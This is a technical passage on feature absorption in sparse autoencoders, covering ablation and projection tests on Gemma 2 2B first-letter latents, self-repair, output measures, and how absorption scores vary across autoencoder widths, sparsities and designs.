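Latent 1085 has one fifth of latent 6510's alignment with the "starts with S" direction, but its activation is five times as large. It therefore supplies roughly as much of that direction on "short" as latent 6510 supplies on other S-words.

In the toy model with full absorption, the child latent's decoder direction contained the parent and child directions in equal amounts. In latent 1085's decoder direction, the component perpendicular to the probe is about eight times as long as the component along it. The perpendicular component presumably holds whatever else the model represents about the word "short". A researcher ranking latents by their cosine with the probe would notice latent 6510 immediately but could easily overlook latent 1085.

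The arithmetic shows what the latents write, but only an ablation can show that the model uses it. On "short", zeroing latent 1085 lowered the output measure by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5 in size.

A drop of 6 is large. A difference between logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so the ratio of S's probability to the geometric mean of the wrong letters' probabilities fell by a factor of about 400 (e⁶). Whether the model would now choose another letter also depends on how far ahead S was before the ablation.

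### Removing the probe direction first

Zeroing latent 1085 removes much more than first-letter information. Because the cosine is 0.12, the component along the probe direction makes up only about 1.4% (0.12²) of the squared length of the vector the latent adds. The other 98.6% might have caused the damage. Perhaps the model recognises the word "short" and looks up its spelling in a later layer, so losing the word would make it fail even if the letter direction played no part. Or perhaps removing any vector of that size disrupts the model.

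Chanin and colleagues tested this with a second ablation. Write p for the probe direction, scaled to length 1, and d for the latent's decoder direction. Projection splits d into a part along p and a remainder at right angles to it:

d = (d · p)p + r

They removed the part along p from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, so zeroing the latent now subtracted only its activation times r. The large effect disappeared, and latent 1085 no longer appeared in their plot of latents with notable effects.

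This null result rules out both alternative explanations on this prompt. Neither an edit of almost the same size (the vector r is 99% as long as d) nor the loss of the word-specific content in r noticeably harmed the model's preference for S.

The null result also shows what caused the original drop. The full ablation can be treated as two steps, one that removes r and one that removes the part along p. The total drop was more than 6, and removing r contributed almost nothing, so nearly all of it came from removing the part along p. Their description doesn't make clear which part was removed first. In a nonlinear network the order can affect the size of the drop at each step, but it doesn't change the total or the conclusion that the probe component was responsible.

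The case for absorption on this word therefore depends on three observations, none of which would be enough alone. The general latent did not activate, another latent added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction, and the model's answer depended on that part of the other latent's contribution. The cosine of 0.12, for example, could have been a harmless overlap between two directions that the model uses for different purposes.

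The control doesn't prove that p is exactly the direction the model uses for S. A probe finds a direction that separates S-words from other words, and the model's own direction may only be close to it. Removing p would then still remove most of the model's direction and give the same result. The experiment also covers only one word. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the intervention supports absorption "for one latent in one dictionary", where a dictionary is an autoencoder's set of latents. That seems right for this experiment, and the wider claim needs similar tests on many words and autoencoders.

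### Changing one letter into another

If the general latents control spelling, editing them should make it possible to switch the model's answer to another letter, as well as to damage it. Chanin and colleagues tested this in layers 0 to 9 with all of Gemma Scope's autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. For each word, they zeroed the general latent for the true first letter, picked a new letter at random, and set the new letter's general latent to its average activation on words that start with that letter. They measured how far the probability of the true letter fell and how far the probability of the new one rose.

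The edits worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150. With the best autoencoders in layers 7 to 9, the edits substantially replaced one letter with the other on average, but they completely changed the answer for some words and had no effect on others. Success also varied with the original letter and the new one in a breakdown for two layer-7 autoencoders, which used 100 words per original letter.

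Absorption would produce this kind of variation. Suppose an experimenter edits the layer-3 autoencoder's latents to change the first letter of "short" from S to T. Zeroing latent 6510 removes nothing, because it is already zero on this word. Raising the general latent for T adds the T direction, but latent 1085 still adds the S direction. The edited activation contains both, so the model may well still answer S. On a word where latent 6510 is active, the same edit removes the S direction and adds the T direction.

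Another possible explanation is that the edits changed the logits by similar amounts on different words but changed the probabilities by very different amounts. For example, suppose S and T are the only possible letters, and an edit shifts the difference between their logits by 5 in favour of T on every word. If S was ahead by 8, it is still ahead by 3, and its probability falls from almost 1 to 0.95. If S was ahead by 3, it is now behind by 2, and its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.12. The first word would look untouched and the second almost fully edited, although the logits shifted equally on both. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter would need each word's change in logits and the activation of its general latent before the edit. Without those, the letter-editing results are consistent with absorption but can't show how many of the failures it caused.

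Chanin and colleagues connect the best L0 values for editing with higher F1 scores for the same latents, but the match is loose. For layers 0 to 12, they report the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of about 25 to 50, well below the best range for editing. Recall may explain the gap. Latents in autoencoders with a higher L0 miss fewer words, so zeroing them removes something more often. They also fire on more words with other first letters, which lowers their F1 score but has little effect on the editing test, because the experimenter zeroes only the latent for the word's true letter.

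### Reporting effects word by word

A tester should report both the ablation effect and the general latent's activation for each input. An average would hide the fact that latent 6510 does not fire on "short", as well as the failures in the letter-editing test. With both numbers, the tester can tell words on which the latent fired but ablating it made no difference from words on which it did not fire and there was nothing to remove.

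If the general latent does not fire on a word, the tester should first confirm that the model gives the correct letter and that the probe detects it in the activation. If both hold, the tester should ablate every latent active on that word, one at a time. Testing only latents with spelling-related labels could miss the absorbing latent, since the label "short" does not indicate that the latent also supplies a first letter. If ablating one latent has a large effect, the projection control shows whether its letter component is responsible. Words on which the general latent fires much more weakly than usual are also worth testing, because in the toy models, partial absorption means that another latent supplies most of the letter direction there too.

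It also helps to run the same loop on words where the general latent fires strongly. If the output measure drops there, the label is wrong only about which words the latent covers. If it doesn't drop, the label has a more basic problem.

The loop sometimes finds no latent with a large effect on a word that the general latent misses. Several latents may each supply part of the direction, so no single ablation removes much of it. The information may also lie in the error term, which the procedure adds back every time, or the model may already have copied it to another token position.

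## Other reasons a behaviour survives an ablation

A model may still name the first letter of a word after a tester zeroes the "starts with S" latent, even if no other latent has absorbed that feature. Information about the letter may remain in the error term or at another token. Later layers may compensate for the ablation, the latent may never have influenced the answer, or the output measure may be too coarse to show a change.

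A tester can narrow down these explanations by checking whether the latent fired. If it did not fire at any edited position, the ablation changed nothing, so neither compensation by later layers nor an insensitive output measure can explain the result. Information about the letter must then reach the output through another latent, several latents together, the error term or another token. If the latent did fire, the ablation removed something, and the tester still has to find out why the behaviour survived.

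### Information in the error term

Chanin and colleagues add the error term back unchanged whenever they zero a latent. If the autoencoder failed to reconstruct the first-letter part of an activation, that part still reaches the later layers whichever latent they zero, so no single ablation has a large effect.

A small error term can still contain all the information about a word's first letter, because that information is itself a small part of the activation. On "short", the model's answer depended on only a small part of the vector that latent 1085 adds.

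To find the letter, a tester can split the activation's component along the probe direction p into its sources:

a · p = Σ f_j (d_j · p) + b_dec · p + e · p

The sum runs over the active latents, and the last term is the error term's contribution. The bias contributes the same amount on every word, so it doesn't help distinguish S-words from others. Suppose the component along p is typically 0.6 higher for S-words than for other words, and the general latent doesn't activate on one S-word. If a single narrower latent supplies 0.55 of the 0.6, absorption is the likely explanation. If all the latents together supply 0.05 and the error term supplies 0.55, the autoencoder has failed to capture the letter on this word.

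This sum shows where the letter information is, but not whether the model uses it. Subtracting (e · p)p from the activation tests this by removing only the letter component of the error term. If the model then gets the letter wrong, and an edit of the same size in a random direction does no harm, the model was using the letter information in the error term. Deleting the whole error term would be a cruder test, because it would also remove everything else the autoencoder missed.

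### Information at another token

In the first-letter prompt, the model reads the word at one token and answers at a later one, so attention has to carry the letter between them. Chanin and colleagues used activation patching to look for the layer where this happens. In activation patching, the experimenter copies an activation from one run into another and checks whether the output changes to match. On a sample prompt, Gemma 2 2B moved the letter from the word's token to the final token at around layer 18.

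After that layer, ablating any latent at the word's token has almost no effect, because the answer no longer depends on that position. This holds even if a general latent fires strongly on "short" at layer 20 and a probe detects the S there. Chanin and colleagues therefore limited their causal tests to layers 0 to 17. They believe absorption continues in the later layers, but these ablations can't show it.

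A tester can check for this by replacing the whole activation at the word's token with the activation from a word that starts with T. If the model still answers S, that position no longer matters at that layer, and testing single latents there can't show whether absorption is present. The tester can then repeat the ablation at an earlier layer or look for the letter at the final token. The check is worth repeating for each type of prompt, because the estimate of layer 18 comes from a single example and other information may move earlier.

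The same problem can arise when several tokens hold the information from the start. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) encountered it in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how the chat model Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its default Assistant voice, the personas it plays and the characters in its stories. To learn what individual latents do, they ran a preliminary check in which they ablated single latents tied to known behaviours, but the behaviour rarely changed.

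They give two reasons for treating these results as false negatives. First, a representation may be split or partly duplicated across latents, so ablating one leaves the others that carry it in place. Second, the model attends to the same information at more than one token, and each token has its own latents, so the model can still get the information from one position after the experimenter removes it at another.

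Danilov and colleagues switched to steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activation. At every token position, they added or subtracted this direction, scaled to twice the latent's peak activation, and compared 72 generated texts per latent with unsteered ones. Because steering adds a signal, other parts of the model that carry the same information can't mask its effect.

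Steering, though, only shows what a direction can make the model do. The model may never use the latent that way in an ordinary run, so some of the ablation results may have been true negatives. Danilov and colleagues give no counts for the preliminary check, and it didn't separate their two reasons. They also steered with 50 random directions per layer, and 36, 30 and 20 of these at the three layers met the same test for a consistent effect as the real latents. The steering results are still informative, because most of the random directions' effects fitted no clear category and none brought out Assistant-like behaviour. But a visible effect from strong steering is weak evidence that a latent normally drives a behaviour.

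### Zero-ablation and mean-ablation

Some experimenters replace a latent's activation with its average instead of zero. Guo and colleagues used both methods and wrote the edit at each token as follows, where z is the latent's activation, d its decoder direction and r its average activation on the task's prompts:

zero-ablation: −z d

mean-ablation: (r − z) d

Where the latent is silent, its activation z is zero, so zero-ablation changes nothing at that token, while mean-ablation adds r d. They compared the estimated effect of each ablation with the prediction of a probe that read only the final token. Under zero-ablation, the probe therefore predicted exactly no change for the 213 latent-task pairs in which the latent never fired at that token. Under mean-ablation, it predicted some change for every pair, because that edit also reached the final token.

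Mean-ablation doesn't solve the problem of silent latents, because it sets a latent to its average activation instead of removing the feature. Suppose a "starts with S" latent has an activation of 10 on 80 of 100 S-words and is silent on the other 20, where narrower latents have absorbed the direction. Its average over the 100 words is 8, so mean-ablation lowers it from 10 to 8 on the 80 words and raises it from 0 to 8 on the other 20.

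| Words | Activation before | Change under zero-ablation | Change under mean-ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 that the latent covers | 10 | −10 | −2 |
| 20 that it misses | 0 | 0 | +8 |

Mean-ablation removes little of the latent's activation on words where it fires and adds much more on words where it doesn't. On "short", the absorbing latent would still write the S direction, and the edit would add more of it. Any effect on that word would show how the model responds to extra S, not that the general latent had been active there. The changes in activation also average to zero across the 100 words, so a mean effect near zero is weak evidence that the latent has no role.

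The result of mean-ablation depends heavily on the texts used to compute the average. If S-words made up 5% of the tokens and the latent fired on the same share of those words, its average would be 0.4, and mean-ablation would be nearly the same as zero-ablation. Mean-ablation often makes sense for components that are active almost all the time, such as attention heads, because zero may be far from any value the later layers normally receive. A sparse latent is already at zero on most tokens, so zero-ablation is the clearer choice for testing which words it covers.

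### Later layers compensate

An ablation can remove the information and still leave the model's output largely unchanged, because later components change their own outputs in response. Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found it in factual recall, where ablating one attention layer increased the effect of another. The paper left open whether the same thing happens with features.

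Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using text from the full training distribution instead of one narrow task. They found self-repair across these models, but later components usually restored only part of a head's direct effect. The amount restored varied greatly between prompts, and on some it exceeded the original effect.

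"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" identifies two mechanisms that partly compensate for ablating an attention head. One is the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. If an ablation shortens that vector from a length of 10 to 9, the rescaling makes everything left in it about 11% larger than it would have been without the ablation. The other involves small sets of neurons that normally subtract part of the head's contribution. When the head is ablated, they subtract less.

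Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this opposition explains most of what looks like repair. On their account, a later component was already opposing the signal before the ablation removed it, and nothing switches on in response to the damage. They tested this on four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged statements true or false. Each statement was paired with one that had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the total effect on the verdict.

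They then varied how much of the signal in those neurons they removed. Write u for a neuron's activation on a statement, u′ for its activation on the partner and v for the value that the experimenter sets. The dose is

λ = (u + u′ − 2v) / (u′ − u)

The dose λ is 1 when v = u (no change), 0 at the midpoint, where the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and −1 when v = u′. Zero-ablation sets v to 0, so its dose depends on u and u′. If u is 3 and u′ is 1, zeroing the neuron gives λ = −2, which overshoots the partner's value. If only u′ is 0, as it might be for a sparse latent, λ is −1. If both are 0, λ is undefined because the component has the same value on both prompts.

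Between −1 and 1, the contribution E of a later component to the verdict followed a straight line:

E = own + γλ

A component with a negative γ counteracts the signal's effect on the output, so removing the signal lowers the output less than it otherwise would. Suppose the component's own term is 1 and γ is −3. It contributes −2 in an ordinary run and 1 once the signal is gone (λ = 0), a rise of 3. If removing the signal would otherwise lower the output measure by 5, the measured drop is about 2.

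If a backup switched on after damage, its response should stay flat up to some dose and then rise, rather than follow a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict two others. The median error was 9% of each component's range, and the predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Where they checked for normalisation, it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, seven of ten attention heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

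These results are good evidence that compensation is often proportional and already in place before the ablation. But they come mainly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to other components may not hold more widely. They studied neurons, attention heads and directions computed from the weights. It is reasonable to guess that the same compensation occurs when an autoencoder latent is ablated, but these experiments didn't test that.

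Comparing the activation's component along the probe direction before and after the ablation (a · p and a′ · p) helps distinguish absorption from self-repair. In absorption, the activation still contains the S direction immediately after the edit because another latent at the same layer contributes it. In self-repair, the direction is weaker at the edited layer, and later layers restore the output. If a′ · p is close to a · p, later layers aren't needed to explain why the behaviour survives.

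If the feature's signal at the edited position has fallen sharply but the output hasn't, the tester can hold the suspected later components at their values from the unablated run. A larger ablation effect would point to compensation, while no change would suggest that a copy of the information had already moved elsewhere. Holding every later component fixed wouldn't work in the first-letter test, because attention has to carry the effect of the edit from the word to the final token.

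### The latent never drove the output

A latent may respond to a property that the model represents but doesn't use for the task. Its activating examples would fit the label and a probe would detect the property, but zeroing the latent wouldn't change the model's behaviour on any word.

For single latents, the length of the vector that an ablation removes is a poor guide to the ablation's effect. In Guo and colleagues' prompt about the language people speak in Turkey, zeroing one latent removed a vector of length 97 but barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing another removed a vector of length 24 and had a clear effect.

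In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found a similar gap in a 27-million-parameter puzzle solver, which isn't a language model. Linear probes predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke a row, column or box rule. But removing the probe directions from the activations had about the same small effect as removing random directions.

They also trained autoencoders on the network's activations. Zeroing the 50 most active latents lowered accuracy on Sudoku cells by 3.63 percentage points, and zeroing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40, a difference well within chance. The procedure they describe has no step that adds the error term back, so imperfect reconstruction could account for part of both drops. The network also receives the puzzle again at every update, so it may be able to recompute a property after an ablation removes it. The results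 are good evidence against relying on probe accuracy or activation strength to find what drives an output, and weaker evidence that the network never uses the properties themselves.

To tell an unused latent from an absorbed feature, the tester can use directional ablation to remove p. If the feature was absorbed, this should damage the answer on "short" even though zeroing the general latent didn't. If removing p does no more damage than removing a random direction, the model probably doesn't depend on p at that position. Running both ablations on words where the general latent fires strongly helps show whether that latent affects spelling at all.

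### The output measure hides the loss

Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, so an ablation can remove most of the correct letter's lead and leave accuracy unchanged. A probability close to 1 can also barely change when the lead shrinks, as in the letter-editing example.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, zeroing a set of ten latents raised the probability of "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.511 on a prompt about the language spoken in Lebanon. None of their ablations on that prompt, or on the ones about Turkey and Italy, changed the top answer, so a tester who recorded only accuracy would have found no effect.

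An averaged measure can also hide important failures. Rodrigues and Kang ablated one of the puzzle solver's two internal states while it drew paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Per-cell accuracy changed little, but the share of valid paths fell by 32.5 percentage points. One wrong cell can break a path of 100 cells even if the other 99 are correct.

Logit differences avoid the ceiling on probability and accuracy, and reporting results for each input avoids the averaging. The test also needs a positive control, an edit that should change the answer. If zeroing the latent doesn't change the measure, but replacing the whole activation at an early layer with one from a T-word does, this shows that the measure can detect a large loss. It may still miss small ones, so a prompt on which the model is less certain makes a better test.

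### Choosing the next test

The table applies when the model gives the correct letter before the ablation and a probe detects the letter at the word's token. More than one row can apply to the same word. For example, when the general latent fires weakly, there may be both partial absorption and some compensation in later layers.

| Observation | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The general latent is silent, and one narrower latent writes most of the probe direction | Absorption | Zero the narrower latent, then repeat with its probe component removed |
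| The general latent is silent, and several latents each write a little of the probe direction | Information shared among latents | Zero them together |
| The latents write little of the probe direction, and the error term contains most of it | Incomplete reconstruction | Remove the error term's component along the probe direction |
| Replacing the whole activation at the word leaves the answer unchanged | The information has moved, or other tokens also hold it | Repeat at an earlier layer and at other tokens |
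| Mean-ablation has an effect where the latent is silent, but zero-ablation doesn't | Mean-ablation added activation | Use zero-ablation to judge coverage |
| The latent fires and the probe direction weakens after the edit, but the output hardly changes | Compensation in later layers, or an earlier copy | Hold suspected later components at their ordinary values |
| Removing the whole probe direction does no more than removing a random one | The model doesn't use that direction here | Test words on which the latent fires strongly |
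| The top answer stays the same, but its lead in logits falls | An insensitive output measure | Report logit differences for each word |

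## Measuring how often absorption happens

The test on "short" found absorption for one word in one autoencoder. To estimate how common absorption is, researchers have to apply fixed criteria to thousands of words and many autoencoders, and the estimate depends a good deal on those criteria. Chanin and colleagues count absorbed words by ablation. Karvonen and colleagues later replaced this with a calculation that uses the probe direction, and the newer papers discussed below use versions of that calculation.

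### Counting absorbed words by ablation

Chanin and colleagues compute their absorption rate for each letter in four steps.

1. Find the general latents. Train k-sparse probes on the autoencoder's latents and keep adding latents while each new one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. A letter that has split into capital and lower-case latents then has two general latents.
2. Collect the missed words. On these test words all the letter's general latents are silent, but the linear probe on the model's own activations detects the letter correctly. If there are more than 200, draw 200 at random.
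3. Estimate the ablation effect of each latent on each missed word.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the most negative effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe detects S in 1,000 test words and the general latent misses 300 of them. The tester samples 200 of the 300, and 80 meet both conditions in step 4. Scaling up to all 300 gives an estimated 120 absorbed words and a rate of 0.12. The general latent's recall is 0.70, so absorption of this kind accounts for 12 of the 30 percentage points of missing recall.

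Zeroing every active latent on every missed word would take a great many runs, so step 3 uses an approximation called integrated gradients. It raises the latents gradually from a baseline to their actual values and averages the gradient of the output measure m along the way. With a baseline of zero, the estimate for latent j is

effect ≈ −f_j × (average of ∂m/∂f_j along the path)

A single path gives an estimate for every latent at once. The estimate is exact if m is a linear function of the latents, and less reliable if the model's response is strongly curved.

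Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting the data, and they describe each as roughly the middle of a range that gives similar results: 0.01 to 0.05 for the F1 gain, 0 to 0.05 for the cosine and 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead. The cosine threshold mainly saves computing time by ruling out latents that obviously don't align with the probe. It is a weak filter, since a random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would exceed the 0.025 threshold about one time in nine. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the required lead of 1.0, which latent 1085 exceeded on "short" with a lead of more than 5.

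The rate probably undercounts absorption. If two latents share the letter and zeroing either one lowers the output measure by 3, neither has the larger effect, so the word isn't counted. A word also isn't counted if the general latent still fires on it, even at a tenth of its usual strength. The rate could also overcount absorption, because the four steps leave out the control that removed the probe component from latent 1085. A latent could pass the four steps because the model's output depended on its word-specific content, even if its letter component was irrelevant.

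The absorption rate can only be measured in layers 0 to 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because in later layers the information about the letter has moved to the final token, and ablating at the word's token no longer detects it.

### Using projections instead

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench, a set of eight tests for comparing autoencoders, and needed a measure that works at any layer. They find the general latents in much the same way, but then calculate how much each latent writes along the probe direction p. For each word that the probe classifies correctly, let

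M = Σ f_j (d_j · p), summed over the general latents

A = Σ f_j (d_j · p), summed over the absorbing latents

An absorbing latent here is any other latent that makes a positive contribution along p and passes the chosen thresholds. The word must meet two conditions. M must be smaller than a · p, the whole activation's component along p, and A must make up at least a set share of a · p. Its score is then

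absorption score = A / (A + M)

A word that fails either condition scores 0. The autoencoder's score is the mean over all the words that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the activation on a word has a component of 10 along the "starts with S" direction, with 3 from the general latents and 6 from the absorbing latents. The score is 6/9, or about 0.67, because it leaves out the remaining 1, which comes from the bias and the error term. Zeroing the general latents would leave 7 of the 10. The ablation-based rate would not count this word, because the general latents are still firing.

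This example combines partial absorption with absorption that may be shared among several latents. Karvonen and colleagues inspected individual cases and found that in some autoencoders most absorption involved one or both. The projection score also doesn't require a prompt that makes the model name the letter, so it can be used on models that can't do so reliably.

What it gives up is evidence that the model uses what the latents write along the probe direction.

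The mean also doesn't show how absorption is distributed across words. If an autoencoder fully absorbs the letter on a fifth of the words and not at all on the rest, its score is 0.2, and zeroing the general latents changes nothing on that fifth. If other latents supply a fifth of the letter signal on every word, the score is also 0.2, but zeroing the general latents removes about four fifths of the signal from the latents on every word. Some papers therefore also report full absorption, the share of words on which the general latents are inactive and another latent supplies much of the letter signal.

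### Different thresholds under one name

Papers that report this score use different settings to calculate it. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) give a minimum cosine of 0.025 and a minimum share of 0.4, and state that these are SAEBench's settings. But Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench paper lists a cosine of −1 and a share of 0, which impose no minimum. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a third set.

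| Source | Minimum cosine with the probe | Minimum share of the activation's component | Absorbing latents allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | −1 | 0 | Any number |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.025 | 0.4 | Not stated |
| *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, mean score | 0.1 | 0.4, combined | Up to 3 |
| The same paper, full absorption | 0.025 | 0.4, from one latent | 1 |

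These choices can change a word's score. Suppose the activation's component along p is again 10 and the general latents supply 9 of it. Of the other active latents, twenty contribute 0.1 each and ten contribute −0.1 each, because they happen to overlap slightly with the probe direction. Only positive contributions count toward A, so with no minimum, A is 2 and the score is 2/11, or 0.18. With a minimum share of 0.4, the score is 0, which is more accurate because no narrower latent has absorbed the letter feature.

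The gap is even wider if the general latents are inactive and the error term accounts for 9.5 of the 10. If stray overlaps supply the other 0.5, the score without a minimum is 0.5/0.5, or 1, which looks like complete absorption. With the 0.4 minimum, the score is 0. The autoencoder has failed to capture the letter on this word, but no latent has absorbed it.

The measured absorption rate also depends on the cosine threshold. For a TopK autoencoder with an L0 of 60, the subspace-aware paper reports a mean absorption of 11.6% but a full absorption of 22.0%. If both measures used the same thresholds, the mean could not be lower than the full absorption rate, because each fully absorbed word would score 1. The mean is probably lower because it requires a cosine of 0.1, while full absorption requires only 0.025. Chanin and colleagues found that most absorbing latents had cosines of about 0.05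 to 0.15, so a threshold of 0.1 could exclude many real cases.

Comparisons between autoencoders in one paper are therefore safer than comparisons across papers. Papers also differ in the direction of the scale. Karvonen and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both report 1 minus the score, so that higher is better. Their scores are converted back below, so higher always means more absorption.

### Width, sparsity, layer and model

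Chanin and colleagues measured the ablation-based absorption rate in all of Gemma Scope's residual-stream autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, up to layer 17. Absorption was more common in wider autoencoders and in those with a lower L0. They saw no obvious pattern by layer, but the rate varied widely between letters, and different autoencoders absorbed different letters. They also trained autoencoders on the early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found absorption with the standard penalty in both models and with the TopK design in Llama.

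Karvonen and colleagues found the same trends with the projection score. They trained seven autoencoder designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption increased with width in all seven, though only slightly in the Matryoshka design, and a higher L0 generally reduced it. They also tested Gemma Scope autoencoders with up to a million latents on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and the wider ones again had more absorption.

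Both trends fit the toy explanation, in which a narrow latent takes over the general direction so that one fewer latent has to activate. A wider autoencoder has room for more single-word latents, and a lower L0 makes each saved activation more valuable. However, Karvonen and colleagues trained all sizes on the same amount of data, so the width trend may partly reflect the largest autoencoders being further from fully trained.

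The same trends make it hard for a tester to choose a width and L0. Wider autoencoders reconstruct activations better and have latents that are easier to label automatically, but their general latents miss more cases. Raising L0 reduces absorption, but Chanin and colleagues found that it tends to produce general latents with low precision, so zeroing the "starts with S" latent would also affect words that start with other letters.

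Scores also differ between language models. Zhu and colleagues compared three designs in two layers of each of four models. The designs were TopK, JumpReLU (which sets activations below a threshold to zero) and their own AbsTopK, which keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values and so allows negative ones. The ranges below cover all three designs and both layers.

| Model | Absorption score | k for TopK and AbsTopK |
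|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20–0.23 | 256 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.24–0.32 | 230 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.33–0.37 | 76 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.46–0.53 | 51 |

Within any one layer, the three designs differed by at most 0.07, much less than the gap between Qwen3-4B and Pythia-70M. Zhu and colleagues set k to about a tenth of the activation's length, so the smaller models also had a much lower L0, and the gap doesn't show that larger models cause less absorption. The comparison between designs may also favour AbsTopK. A latent with a negative activation and a decoder direction pointing away from the probe adds to the letter direction, but a minimum cosine of 0.025 would exclude it from the count.

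Compressing the language model seems to make little difference to absorption. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights from Gemma 2 2B's attention and feed-forward matrices. An autoencoder trained on the original model and one trained from scratch on the compressed model had comparable absorption scores when tested on the compressed model.

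### Matryoshka autoencoders

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compared autoencoder designs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Matryoshka autoencoders had the least absorption, most clearly at an L0 of 40 to 200. They report a 30–40% advantage for such hierarchical designs on absorption and on one of their tests that ablates sets of latents. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka was often no better than the other designs. It also reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately than TopK at the same L0, so choosing by reconstruction alone would have meant passing over the design with the least absorption.

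*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* found nearly the opposite on GPT-2 Small. It trained each design on layer 7 with 24,576 decoder directions and 300 million tokens. The table gives first-letter absorption in per cent, averaged over three training runs. BatchTopK is the TopK variant that limits the total number of active latents across a batch. The next subsection explains the subspace-aware design.

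| Design | Mean, L0 60 | Mean, L0 120 | Mean, L0 240 | Full, L0 60 | Full, L0 120 | Full, L0 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 22.8 | 17.8 |
| BatchTopK | 9.1 | 25.3 | 32.4 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 28.1 |
| Matryoshka | 17.9 | 37.5 | 52.1 | 19.3 | 35.0 | 46.6 |
| Subspace-aware | 10.7 | 11.3 | 21.5 | 16.3 | 8.7 | 7.8 |

Matryoshka has the highest mean absorption at every L0 in the table, and at L0s of 120 and 240 the gap is much larger than the variation between training runs. Absorption tends to rise with L0, whereas on Gemma 2 2B it fell. Width has no consistent effect. When width increased from 12,288 to 49,152 decoder directions at an L0 of 60, full absorption in TopK rose from 17.0% to 25.5%, while mean absorption in BatchTopK fell from 18.5% to 10.6%.

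The different thresholds may explain part of this conflict, but probably not all of it, since full absorption in the Matryoshka design also more than doubled between an L0 of 60 and 240. The choice of language model may also contribute. Karvonen and colleagues saw substantially different patterns on the small model Pythia-160M than on Gemma 2 2B, and suggested that smaller models represent concepts such as spelling less robustly. There is good evidence that Matryoshka training and a higher L0 reduce absorption on Gemma 2 2B, but anyone testing another model should measure these effects again.

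### Subspace-aware autoencoders and concept families

The subspace-aware design changes the unit that switches on and off, because some features need more than one direction. In Mistral-7B, for example, the activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, which no single direction can describe. An ordinary autoencoder may use many latents to cover the circle, each representing a small part of it.

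The subspace-aware autoencoder arranges its latents in groups. The GPT-2 version has 4,096 groups of six, and the encoder keeps the 20 groups with the largest overall activation, which gives an L0 of 120. An active group can write any combination of its six decoder directions, and a penalty discourages it from using more than it needs. One group can therefore represent both that a word is a weekday and which weekday it is, so a separate "Tuesday" latent should be less likely to absorb the general weekday direction.

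*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* also extends the absorption test from letters to ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. For each family, a linear probe learns to detect any member in ordinary text. The test then measures how much of the probe direction comes from the units chosen to represent the family and how much comes from other units. The results below are for an L0 of 120.

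| Design | Mean family absorption | Full family absorption |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 52.7% | 25.0% |
| BatchTopK | 55.2% | 29.6% |
| Matryoshka | 46.4% | 25.2% |
| Subspace-aware | 23.9% | 10.9% |

Absorption is not confined to spelling, and the three ordinary designs have higher mean scores on families than on letters. The subspace-aware design's family score isn't fully comparable with theirs, because the test treats each group of six latents as one unit in that design but each single latent as a unit in the others. A larger unit has more ways to stay active on every member of a family. When the group size fell from six to two, the design's mean family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, almost as high as Matryoshka's.

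The letter results are fairer in this respect because that test scores the six latents of a group separately. On that test, most of the advantage at an L0 of 120 remained with groups of two, and mean absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%. But BatchTopK did slightly better at an L0 of 60, and so did TopK at L0s of 60 and 120 when the autoencoders had 12,288 decoder directions. On Mistral-7B, mean letter absorption was 25.9%, compared with 66.1% for a published autoencoder, but the published one had twice as many latents and an L0 of 285 instead of 80.

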